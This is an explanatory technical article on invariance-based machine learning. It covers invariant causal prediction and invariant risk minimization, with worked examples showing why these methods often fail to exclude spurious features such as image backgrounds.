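# Invariance-based learning and why it often fails to exclude spurious features

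## Environments, spurious features and kinds of invariance

Invariance-based learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a predictor on several datasets and try to keep only the input features whose relation to the target is the same in all of them. The target is what the predictor has to predict, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. An early method, invariant causal prediction (2016), searches for causes among measured variables. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, IRM, for neural networks that work on raw inputs such as pixels. These methods aim to fix a real weakness of ordinary training, but theory and experiments have since shown that they often fail to exclude the features they should. Work on language models now includes a similar proposal, that truth is whatever stays invariant across prompts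 and contexts.

The standard example is an image classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most cow pictures show green pasture and most camel pictures show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, green for cow and beige for camel. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. Arjovsky and colleagues present this as a thought experiment, but the beach example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, "cow" was among the top five labels, with 99% confidence. For a cow by the sea, the tagger returned water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

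Beery and colleagues also measured the effect using camera traps, motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in one spot, so the background hardly changes between pictures. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it on pictures from those locations and nine new ones. It misidentified the animal in 19% of pictures from the familiar locations and 41% from the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so the background was probably not the only difference between locations. Lighting and camera type also vary.

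Models built since those 2018 networks have the same weakness, though its size is in dispute. The CounterAnimal test, as *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP, a widely used family of models that learn from images paired with captions, does significantly worse on the unusual ones. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), reliance on backgrounds alone cannot explain that gap. One reason, according to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), is that the test sorts pictures into easy and hard by CLIP's own accuracy, so the hard set also includes animals that CLIP merely confuses with similar ones. Models that describe images in words sometimes report objects that are not there, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language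 Models* (2026) traces part of this to objects and backgrounds that occur together in the training data.

### Features, environments and risk

A feature is any quantity that a predictor can compute from the input, such as the greenness of a picture or the outline of an animal in it. An environment is one of several datasets or conditions that share the same input and target variables but differ in their distribution, such as photographs from one camera location or one country, or patients from one hospital. A spurious feature predicts the target in the training data through a relation that can change or reverse in other environments. An invariant feature has the same relation to the target in every environment of interest, including those not yet sampled.

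Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It pools the training data and picks the predictor with the lowest average error. "Risk" is the technical word for expected error, and the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is $R^e(f)$. Invariance-based learning has a different aim, which Arjovsky and colleagues write as the out-of-distribution risk

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

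the error in the worst environment out of the set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ of all environments. The training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ are only a few members of that set.

A small example from the same paper shows how much the two aims can differ. Let $X_1$ be random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let the target $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Then $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A linear regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ gives the coefficient 1 in both. A regression on $X_2$ gives $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$, which is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.98 in the second. This difference is small, and ERM does not take it into account. On data pooled equally from both environments, the best linear rule puts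 a weight of 1/16 on $X_1$ and 15/16 on $X_2$, because $X_2$ is the better predictor. This rule's average squared error is about 0.94, compared with 15 for the rule that uses $X_1$ alone.

If a new environment fixes $X_2$ at one million, the ERM rule predicts a value near 940,000 whatever $Y$ is. Because $X_2$ can be made arbitrarily large in a new environment, only the rule that uses $X_1$ alone has finite out-of-distribution risk. However, that rule predicts less accurately than the ERM rule in every environment that resembles the training data.

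### What shuffling throws away

Most machine-learning datasets come with data from different sources already mixed. The makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, started with samples by different writers under different conditions and shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike, but it also discards the record of what was stable from writer to writer. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point with pictures of cows. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. Comparing the two figures shows that the link between cows and pasture varies by country. If the pictures are pooled in equal parts, the only figure left is 85%, which doesn't show whether the link is stable.

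Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that pooled data alone cannot identify the invariant features. Their example has two features and a label, each either 0 or 1. In the pooled data, $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ matches it 85% of the time. One process that yields these data has $X_1$ as the stable feature, matching at 75% in every environment, while $X_2$ matches at 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. Another process has $X_2$ as the stable feature, matching at 85% in every environment, while $X_1$ matches at 80% and 70%. The pooled tables are identical, so no algorithm given only the pooled examples can tell which feature to keep. Lin and colleagues show that for any pooled distribution in their setting, some other process produces the same distribution with different invariant features.

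Another experiment used images of digits in two colours. EIIL, which guesses the environments from pooled data, reached 67% accuracy on shifted test data when the digit's shape was the stable feature. When colour was the stable feature, it reached only 18%, because its built-in preference still led it to rely on shape. IRM, given the true environment labels, reached 66% when shape was stable and 85% when colour was. Cleverer processing of the pooled data therefore cannot replace knowing which environment each example came from. Methods that appear to work without this information rely on an assumption instead.

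### Three conditions under one name

With environment labels, researchers can check whether something stays the same across environments, but they have meant at least three things by "invariance". Here $\Phi(X)$ denotes the features that a model computes from the input $X$.

- **Same features:** $P(\Phi(X))$ is equal across environments. The features are equally common everywhere, whatever the labels do.
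- **Same features given the label:** $P(\Phi(X) \mid Y)$ is equal across environments. Cows look alike everywhere, and so do camels.
- **Same label given the features:** $P(Y \mid \Phi(X))$ is equal across environments. A picture with given features is equally likely to show a cow wherever it comes from.

These kinds of invariance are different, though they sound alike. Each row of the table below shows a feature for which exactly one of them holds. The figures are invented, and each pair gives the values in the first and second environments, in that order.

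| Feature and label | Feature present | Feature present, given the label | Label true, given the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green background, cow | 50%, 50% | 80%, 90% | 80%, 90% |
| Outline detector, cow | 50%, 74% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 97% |
| Dry season, poor harvest | 50%, 90% | 80%, 97% | 80%, 80% |

In the first row, half the animals are cows in both environments, and camels stand on green 20% of the time in the first environment and 10% in the second. In the middle row, a detector fires on 80% of cows and 20% of camels in both environments, but cows make up half of the animals in the first and 90% in the second. In the last row, the harvest is poor in 80% of dry seasons and 20% of other seasons, and dry seasons make up half of all seasons in the first environment and 90% in the second.

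A method that requires the features to have the same distribution in both environments keeps the green background, the one feature it should remove. Requiring the same distribution of features given the label removes the dry season, a genuine cause. Requiring the same distribution of the label given the features removes the outline detector. The detector works identically in both environments, but when it does not fire, the animal is a cow 20% of the time in the first environment and 69% of the time in the second.

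IRM weakens the condition that the distribution of the label given the features be the same across environments, requiring only that the average match. The two conditions are equivalent for a yes-or-no label, because its average determines its whole distribution, but not for a numerical target. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ changes while its average is $X_1$ in both. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, note that many of IRM's successors went back to requiring more than a matching average.

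Arjovsky and colleagues chose this condition partly because of how the others behave when label frequencies change. In their example, half of the cases are positive in one environment and nine tenths in another. Requiring the features to have the same distribution in both environments makes the classifier predict "positive" equally often in both, so a classifier that is always right in the first can be right at most 60% of the time in the second. (They give the limit as 20%, but by their own numbers it is 60%.) Without this requirement, the classifier from the first environment would have worked unchanged in the second. Requiring the features to have the same distribution given the label avoids this problem, but it fails when the mix of inputs changes and the label follows from the input, as with the dry seasons. According to *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021),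 sometimes only constant features, which carry no information, satisfy it.

*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) argues that the right invariance condition depends on what causes what. Wang and Veitch assume that the causal relations are the same in every environment, and that the only thing that varies is the strength of the link between the label and some nuisance factor, such as the lighting in a photograph. They then ask what must be true of features that the nuisance factor does not affect.

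When the label causes the input, as eye disease causes the look of a retina in a photograph, features unaffected by the nuisance factor have the same distribution given the label in every environment. When the input contains both causes and effects of the label, as a set of medical tests might, the label has the same distribution given those features, and IRM is a reasonable approximation. In a third kind of problem, the input helps to produce the label, and a hidden factor influences both the label and the nuisance factor. Wang and Veitch's example is judging whether a product review is helpful, where upbeat people write differently and rate more kindly. In this case, the features themselves have the same distribution in every environment. Enforcing the wrong condition can increase a model's dependence on the nuisance factor.

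Wang and Veitch observe that IRM users routinely rebalance the labels to make each equally common in every environment, often without reporting it. Rebalancing would make the outline detector in the table satisfy IRM's condition, and it amounts to a different assumption about causes. The theorem shows that features free of the nuisance factor satisfy the matching condition, but the converse need not hold.

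All of this assumes that the process generating the label is stable. If it changes between environments, even the label's true causes can fail to predict it in the same way. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) relaxes the invariance requirement for such cases by splitting the relation between features and label into a constant part and a part that depends on the environment.

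### The word "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or from a third variable that influences the other two, rather than from one causing the other. Such a correlation can still be stable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both, and changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious. It is also reliable, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well.

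A correlation can also be unstable without being spurious. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the target causes $X_2$, so statisticians would not call their correlation spurious, yet it changes across environments. For this reason, Rosenfeld and colleagues use "environmental" instead of "spurious" for features whose distribution varies between environments. They object that recent work has stretched "spurious" to cover anything that correlates with the label without causing it.

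Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Most judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it carried over to new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it did harm. Invariance-based learning tries to make the second of these tests precise, but a feature that passes it may still fail the others.

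### Training environments and all environments

None of the three conditions specifies which environments it covers. The out-of-distribution risk is defined over all environments, but a learning algorithm has access only to the training environments, and a feature can be invariant across those without being invariant across all of them.

This happens most simply when the training environments are too alike. If one large dataset is split at random into two halves, every feature is invariant across them, including greenness, because both halves have the same distribution. Similarly, if photographers in two countries happen to take 80% of their cow pictures on pasture and 80% of their camel pictures on sand, background satisfies all three conditions exactly, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from the outline of the animal. Data from a third country, where cows graze on beaches, would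 show that background is not invariant. Adding environments can only reduce the set of features that pass, and how many environments are needed, and of what kind, is a theoretical question.

No dataset contains the set of all environments, which Arjovsky and colleagues define to include hypothetical conditions, such as the Sun being switched off, as well as observable ones. They count a change as valid only if it preserves the average of the target given its direct causes and keeps the noise in the target within a finite range. Under those limits, they state that a predictor is invariant across all environments if and only if it uses just the direct causes of the target. This result depends on the limits, and a different choice of what may vary would pick out different features. Even with these limits, invariance is not enough, because a predictor that ignores its input and always returns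 the same number can be perfectly invariant but useless.

Testing which features stay the same across contexts singles out the wanted feature only if that feature passes the test and every unwanted feature that predicts as well fails it in the few contexts available.

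## Invariant causal prediction: finding causes by what stays the same

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) applies this kind of test to a list of measured variables, with a proven guarantee about the result. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed it in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015; journal version 2016) as a way to find the causes of a target from data gathered under several conditions.

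### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation computes one variable from its direct causes and a noise term of its own. A set of such equations, one per variable, describes how a system produces its data. The example with $X_1$ and $X_2$ from the previous section has three:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2.$$

The arrow means that the left side gets its value from the right side. Raising $X_1$ by hand raises $Y$, but raising $Y$ by hand does not change $X_1$.

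An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. It may fix a variable at a value, as in $X_2 \leftarrow 0$, or make a milder change, such as doubling the variance of $N_1$. Each intervention gives the data a new distribution and so creates a new environment.

Suppose rain wets the soil and wet soil feeds a crop. Rainfall then predicts the harvest until a farmer installs sprinklers that control the soil's moisture. This intervention replaces the equation for moisture, so rainfall stops predicting the harvest, but soil of a given moisture still yields as much as before. The number of full sacks in the barn also predicts the harvest until someone sells half of them. Of the three variables, only soil moisture, the direct cause, keeps its relation to the harvest under both interventions.

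The distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes depends only on the equation for $Y$ and the noise in $Y$, so it stays the same under an intervention on any variable other than $Y$. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Until ICP, according to Bühlmann, nobody had seriously considered the reverse step from invariance to causes, perhaps because establishing invariance takes large datasets. The reverse step is also harder to justify, since sets of variables other than the direct causes may be invariant too.

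### The method step by step

ICP starts with samples of the target $Y$ and $p$ other variables from at least two environments. The user does not need to know which variables the interventions affected, or how.

1. List every subset of the $p$ variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test the hypothesis that a single regression of $Y$ on those variables holds in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals. A residual is the difference between the actual value of $Y$ and the regression's prediction.
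3. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen error level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
4. Output the variables that belong to every subset kept.

Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test for linear models. The first fits the regression on all environments except one and checks whether its errors on the remaining environment are larger than expected by chance. The second, which is faster, fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

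A variant of the three-equation example illustrates the steps. The noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in both environments, the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1, and the variance of $X_1$ rises from 10 in the first environment to 20 in the second. With unlimited data, the regressions give the following results.

| Subset | Coefficients, first environment | Coefficients, second environment | Residual variance, first and second | Test |
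|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 20, 30 | rejects |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10, 10 | accepts |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 | rejects |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.91 | accepts |

The last row shows why step 4 is needed. The regression on both variables passes even though $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, because the intervention changed neither the noise in $Y$ nor the noise in $X_2$. A method that kept the most accurate invariant regression would choose this one and rely mostly on $X_2$. ICP instead takes the intersection of the two accepted subsets, which contains only $X_1$.

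### The guarantee, and why the output may be empty

Write $S^*$ for the set of direct causes and $\hat{S}$ for ICP's output. Peters and colleagues prove that

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the output has at most a 5% chance of containing any variable that is not a direct cause. This is because the set $S^*$ of direct causes is invariant, so a valid test accepts it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever the test accepts it, $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection, so the output contains only variables in $S^*$.

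With $p$ variables there are $2^p$ tests, which would normally require a stricter error level for each. ICP needs no such correction, because only the test of $S^*$ has to be correct. Wrongly accepting another subset can only shrink the intersection. In the table above, the regressions on $X_2$ alone barely differ between environments, so with a small sample the test would probably accept that subset too. No variable belongs to all three accepted subsets, so the output would be empty, and ICP would miss a cause but not report a false one.

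An empty output therefore means that ICP could not confirm any cause, not that none exists. The output is empty whenever the test finds no difference in the distribution of $Y$ between environments, because the empty subset then passes, and whenever two accepted subsets have no variable in common. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) gives an example in which the subsets $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$ are both invariant, so ICP returns nothing. In a second example, every invariant subset contains variable 1 and ICP returns only that variable, although $Y$ has other causes. The output is not an invariant set in either example, so someone who wants a stable predictor cannot just regress on it. According to *Orthogonal Structure Search for Efficient Causal Discovery from Observational Data* (2019), the intersection is often empty in practice, which makes ICP too cautious for many uses.

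Simulations by Peters and colleagues show the same tradeoff. They drew 100 random linear systems with differing settings and generated 1,000 datasets from each. ICP kept the rate of false inclusions at or below 5% in every setting, while the rate for every rival method reached 40% or more in some settings. ICP was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 settings, while LiNGAM, which infers the direction of cause and effect from the shape of the noise, was best in 54.

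They also tested ICP on real interventions, using measurements of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. To predict whether one gene influences another, they withheld the strain without the first gene, then used it to check the prediction. Of about nine million possible pairs, ICP selected eight that they could check, and six were correct by their criterion. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and the top eight pairs from each competing method included only one or two correct pairs. When they loosened the requirement for how well the model had to fit, ICP selected 21 pairs, of which nine were correct.

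### Example 1: when the noise in the target changes

The guarantee requires that no intervention act on the target, and changing the noise in $Y$ counts as acting on it. In the original example from Arjovsky and colleagues (their Example 1), the variance $\sigma^2$ of both $N_1$ and $N_Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

A regression of $Y$ on both variables gives the coefficients $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. These are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $X_2$ by noise of variance 1, and the regression weights each variable in proportion to its precision, the inverse of its noise variance. The coefficients therefore change with $\sigma^2$, while the regression on $X_1$ alone keeps its coefficient of 1.

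Suppose that $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.1 in a new environment. $X_1$ now predicts $Y$ more precisely than $X_2$ does, and the best weights reverse to about 0.91 on $X_1$ and 0.09 on $X_2$. The rule that ERM learned from the pooled training data still puts 15/16 of its weight on $X_2$, so most of the noise in $X_2$ passes into its predictions. Its average squared error is about 0.88, compared with 0.1 for the rule that uses $X_1$ alone. Always predicting zero would give an error of 0.2, the variance of $Y$, which is less than a quarter of the ERM rule's error.

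The stable rule is thus the right one to look for, but the ICP test rejects it.

| Subset | Coefficients, first environment | Coefficients, second environment | Residual variance, first and second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 20, 40 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10, 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95, 0.98 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.91, 0.95 |

The coefficient on $X_1$ is the same in both environments, but the residual variance doubles, and ICP also requires the residuals to match. With unlimited data, the test rejects all four subsets, so the output is empty.

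A moderate sample can lead to a worse result. With a few hundred observations per environment, the test would easily detect that the residual variance has doubled but would usually miss differences of 2% to 5%. It would therefore reject $X_1$ and accept both subsets that contain $X_2$, so ICP would output $X_2$, an effect of the target. The protection described earlier no longer applies, because it depended on the true set passing the test.

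How often this happens is unclear. In the simulations by Peters and colleagues, the random interventions sometimes acted on the target as well, but the rate of false inclusions still stayed within 5%. Arjovsky and colleagues ran ICP on larger versions of Example 1 and found that it usually erred by rejecting most variables, including the causes.

If interventions act directly on the target in at most $V$ environments, Peters and colleagues suggest letting ICP accept any subset that is invariant after some $V$ environments are removed. This does not help in Example 1, because removing one of the two environments leaves only one, in which every subset passes and the output is empty. IRM avoids the problem by dropping the requirement on residuals.

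### Hidden common causes

A hidden variable that influences both the target and one of its causes can also make the true causes fail the test. Let $H$ be an unmeasured variable with variance 1, and let $X \leftarrow H + N_X$ and $Y \leftarrow X + H + N_Y$. The effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1 in every environment, but regressing $Y$ on $X$ mixes this effect with the influence of $H$ and gives the coefficient $1 + 1/(1+v)$, where $v$ is the variance of $N_X$. An intervention that raises $v$ from 1 to 4 moves the coefficient from 1.5 to 1.2, and ICP rejects $X$ even though the way $Y$ is generated has not changed.

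Usually the result is a loss of power. If no subset passes, ICP makes no claim. Peters and colleagues give a case in which the output is strictly wrong because the direct cause fails the test and ICP returns an indirect cause instead. They prove that, barring exact cancellations between effects, the variables in the intersection are direct or indirect causes of the target, not its effects. This holds for the true distributions, so it does not rule out the small-sample error in Example 1.

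Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, show that a hidden link in the chain from $X$ to $Y$ does not break invariance, provided no intervention acts on that link. ICP then treats $X$ as a direct cause, which is correct relative to the measured variables. If no one had recorded soil moisture in the farming example, rainfall would take its place and pass the test until someone installed sprinklers, which change soil moisture directly.

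For hidden common causes, Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test, which checks whether some coefficient $\gamma$ makes the distribution of $Y - \gamma X$ the same in every environment. In the example with $H$, only the true effect, $\gamma = 1$, does so. Ordinary regression cannot find this $\gamma$, and the time needed to search all possible values grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) uses a condition that is easier to compute, namely that the average product of the residual and each variable is constant across environments. But it assumes that the hidden variable has the same distribution everywhere and that interventions change only the noise in the measured variables.

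### Too few interventions, or the wrong ones

The guarantee holds however similar the environments are, but if they are identical, every subset passes and the output is always empty. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP recovers all direct causes of the target in a linear system with Gaussian noise if, for each variable other than the target, there is an environment that intervenes on that variable alone. Two environments are enough if the second randomly rescales or shifts the noise of every variable except the target. In some systems, a single intervention is enough if it acts on a cause that all the other causes feed into. Intervening on an effect of the target can only rule out that effect, and intervening on a variable unconnected to the rest doesn't help.

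Interventions can also fail to reveal causes because effects cancel. Suppose that $Y$ is the sum of two causes and some noise, and that the second cause equals minus the first plus noise. If the two causes have equally distributed noise, setting either one to zero leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged. The empty subset then passes, so ICP finds neither cause. Exact cancellation is a coincidence, but near-cancellation has much the same effect in finite samples. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) reports this loss of power in simulations, and a similar loss for targets with three causes, where a subset of the causes often passes on its own. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) describes the same problem in data with fewer interventions than variables.

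When nobody has run an experiment, researchers can sometimes make environments by splitting a dataset. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American pupils, using 13 attributes to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of the attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Two variables had effects that differed from zero at 90% confidence in all of these subsets: the pupil's test score, which raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree, which lowered it. There is no experiment to check this result against. The method also requires that the variable used for the split not be an effect of the outcome. Distance to a college meets this condition because it precedes the degree and is not affected by it. Income at age 40 does not,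 because a degree affects income, so pupils with the same attributes would have different chances of a degree in the two groups.

### Variables that someone has measured

ICP also needs a list of candidate variables that includes the causes, and the list has to be short because the number of subsets to test doubles with each added variable. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues first used a standard regression method to pick ten candidate genes for each target, then tested only subsets of up to three. If the preselection misses a cause, that cause becomes a hidden variable. Better algorithms can help in favourable cases, but *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard, even for linear relations and two environments. No known algorithm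 therefore solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none can.

In a photograph, the measured variables are hundreds of thousands of pixels. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, causation presumably runs between the things in front of the camera, and no pixel causes the animal to be a cow. Even a search of every subset of pixels would therefore find no correct one, so a method for images must first construct its variables from the pixels, as IRM tries to do.

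## Invariant risk minimization: the objective and its practical penalty

IRM constructs variables instead of choosing among measured ones. It trains a representation $\Phi$, a function that turns a raw input into features, together with a classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, $w$ is usually the last layer and $\Phi$ is everything before it. The whole predictor is $w \circ \Phi$, which applies $\Phi$ first and then $w$.

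Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a predictor that works in new environments, and they thought this rarely requires a full list of causes. One of their examples is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which holds in every laboratory even though it is hard to say which of its quantities causes which. They treat this kind of stability as the useful part of causation and look for it directly in raw inputs such as pixels.

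Arjovsky and colleagues did not expect searching for invariance to help everywhere. When people label pictures, the label depends on the pixels in much the same way in every environment, so ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding. By this argument, the difficulty with the cows and camels is mostly a shortage of cows on beaches in the training data. When a classifier predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray, however, the tumour produces the image, and the relation between image and label can change between environments.

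### The definition

A representation elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if some classifier $w$ is optimal in all of them at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

A $\Phi$ that records only the green background from the earlier table fails the invariance constraint, because the best classifier gives a green picture a cow probability of 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other.

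IRM looks for the most accurate predictor that passes:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi),$$

where the minimum covers only those pairs of $\Phi$ and $w$ that meet the condition above in every training environment.

The problem has two levels, because checking one candidate $\Phi$ means solving another minimization, the search for the best classifier, in every training environment.

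For the two most common measures of error, the definition has a simpler form. Under squared error, the best prediction for a given feature value is the average of the target among inputs with that value. Under cross-entropy, the usual measure for classification, it is the probability of each class. If $w$ can be any function, one classifier is therefore optimal everywhere exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

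for every two environments $e$ and $e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. For a yes-or-no label, this means that the label is independent of the environment given the representation, $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$. Someone who knows the features of a picture learns nothing more about its label from the name of the country.

For a numerical target, independence is the stronger requirement, and *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) uses it to define invariance. Neither condition restricts feature values that occur in just one environment. For example, pictures from one of two countries might all carry a watermark that pictures from the other lack. If $\Phi$ kept the watermark, the two countries would share no feature values, and $\Phi$ would satisfy both conditions whatever else it contained.

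### From the constraint to a penalty

To make the problem solvable by ordinary neural network training, Arjovsky and colleagues first replaced the constraint with a penalty:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e).$$

The term $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term relative to the training error.

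The obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$ is the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for that environment. For squared error and a linear classifier, least squares gives the best classifier directly:

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e) Y^e], \qquad \mathbb{D}_{\text{dist}} = \| w - w^e_\Phi \|^2.$$

Example 1 shows why this is a bad penalty. Let $\Phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$, so that $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ the representation keeps, and let $w = (1, 0)$, which uses only the first feature. The right answer is $c = 0$. In the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best classifier is $(0.09,\ 0.91/c)$. When $c$ is small but not zero, least squares compensates for the shrinkage with a very large second weight, which makes the distance from $w$ very large too.

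The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, which is avoidable. A linear classifier is optimal exactly when it satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top] w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, so the penalty can measure the gap between their two sides:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}} = \big\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e) Y^e] \big\|^2.$$

In the example, this equals $100c^2$. The table compares the two penalties as $c$ approaches the right answer.

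| Penalty | $c = 10$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.01$ | $c = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between classifiers | 0.83 | 1.65 | 83 | 8,265 | 0 |
| Gap in the normal equations | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

Training adjusts $c$ in small steps that lower the penalty. Under the distance penalty, these steps move $c$ away from zero, which gives $X_2$ a larger role. Arjovsky and colleagues describe this penalty as approaching zero for large $c$. With these numbers it approaches 0.83 instead, but $c$ still moves in the same direction. Under the normal-equation penalty, the steps move $c$ to zero.

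Rescaling can bring the new penalty close to zero for any predictor. Halving $\Phi$ and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged but divides $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ by four, and this can be repeated indefinitely. Arjovsky and colleagues prevented this rescaling by fixing $w$ at a nonzero value, which rules out no predictor because a change in $\Phi$ can make up for any change in $w$.

They then proved that, for linear predictors, the fixed classifier can be the single number 1. Let $v$ be the weights of a linear predictor. Some representation with a simultaneously optimal classifier produces $v$ if and only if

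$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

The gradient $\nabla R^e(v)$ gives the rate at which the error changes as each weight increases, and its dot product with $v$ is the rate of change when all the weights grow in proportion. The condition therefore requires that multiplying all the predictions by a constant does not reduce the error in any environment.

The last step extends the penalty beyond squared error. The gap in the normal equations is half the derivative of the squared error with respect to $w$, and other measures of error have such a derivative too. The result is IRMv1:

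$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is a dummy multiplier that always equals 1. For squared error, the derivative with respect to $w$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$. For a binary label under cross-entropy, it is $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(p - Y)]$, where $\Phi$ is the network's raw score and $p$ is the probability computed from it. Training estimates these averages from small random batches. Squaring one noisy estimate would overstate the penalty on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the estimates from two separate batches of the same environment.

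Example 1 has a simple enough solution to check by hand. For the rule $aX_1 + bX_2$, the derivative in the environment with noise variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$2\big[\sigma^2 (a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2\big].$$

The derivative can be zero at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if the expression in round brackets and $b^2$ are both zero. Only two rules satisfy this: predicting $X_1$ with coefficient 1, and always predicting zero. The objective selects the first because its total training error is 30, against 60 for the second. The ERM rule, with weights 1/16 and 15/16, has a derivative of $+0.59$ in the first environment and $-0.59$ in the second. Its predictions are slightly too large in the first and slightly too small in the second, but ERM does not correct this because the two derivatives cancel in the pooled data.

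This works only if the weight $\lambda$ is large. The ERM rule's total error is only 1.9, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 41 before the rule that uses $X_1$ alone has a lower objective value. Success also depends on how the environments differ. If only the variance of $X_1$ changes, as in the variant used to illustrate ICP, the regression on both variables is also invariant, and IRM selects it because its error is lower.

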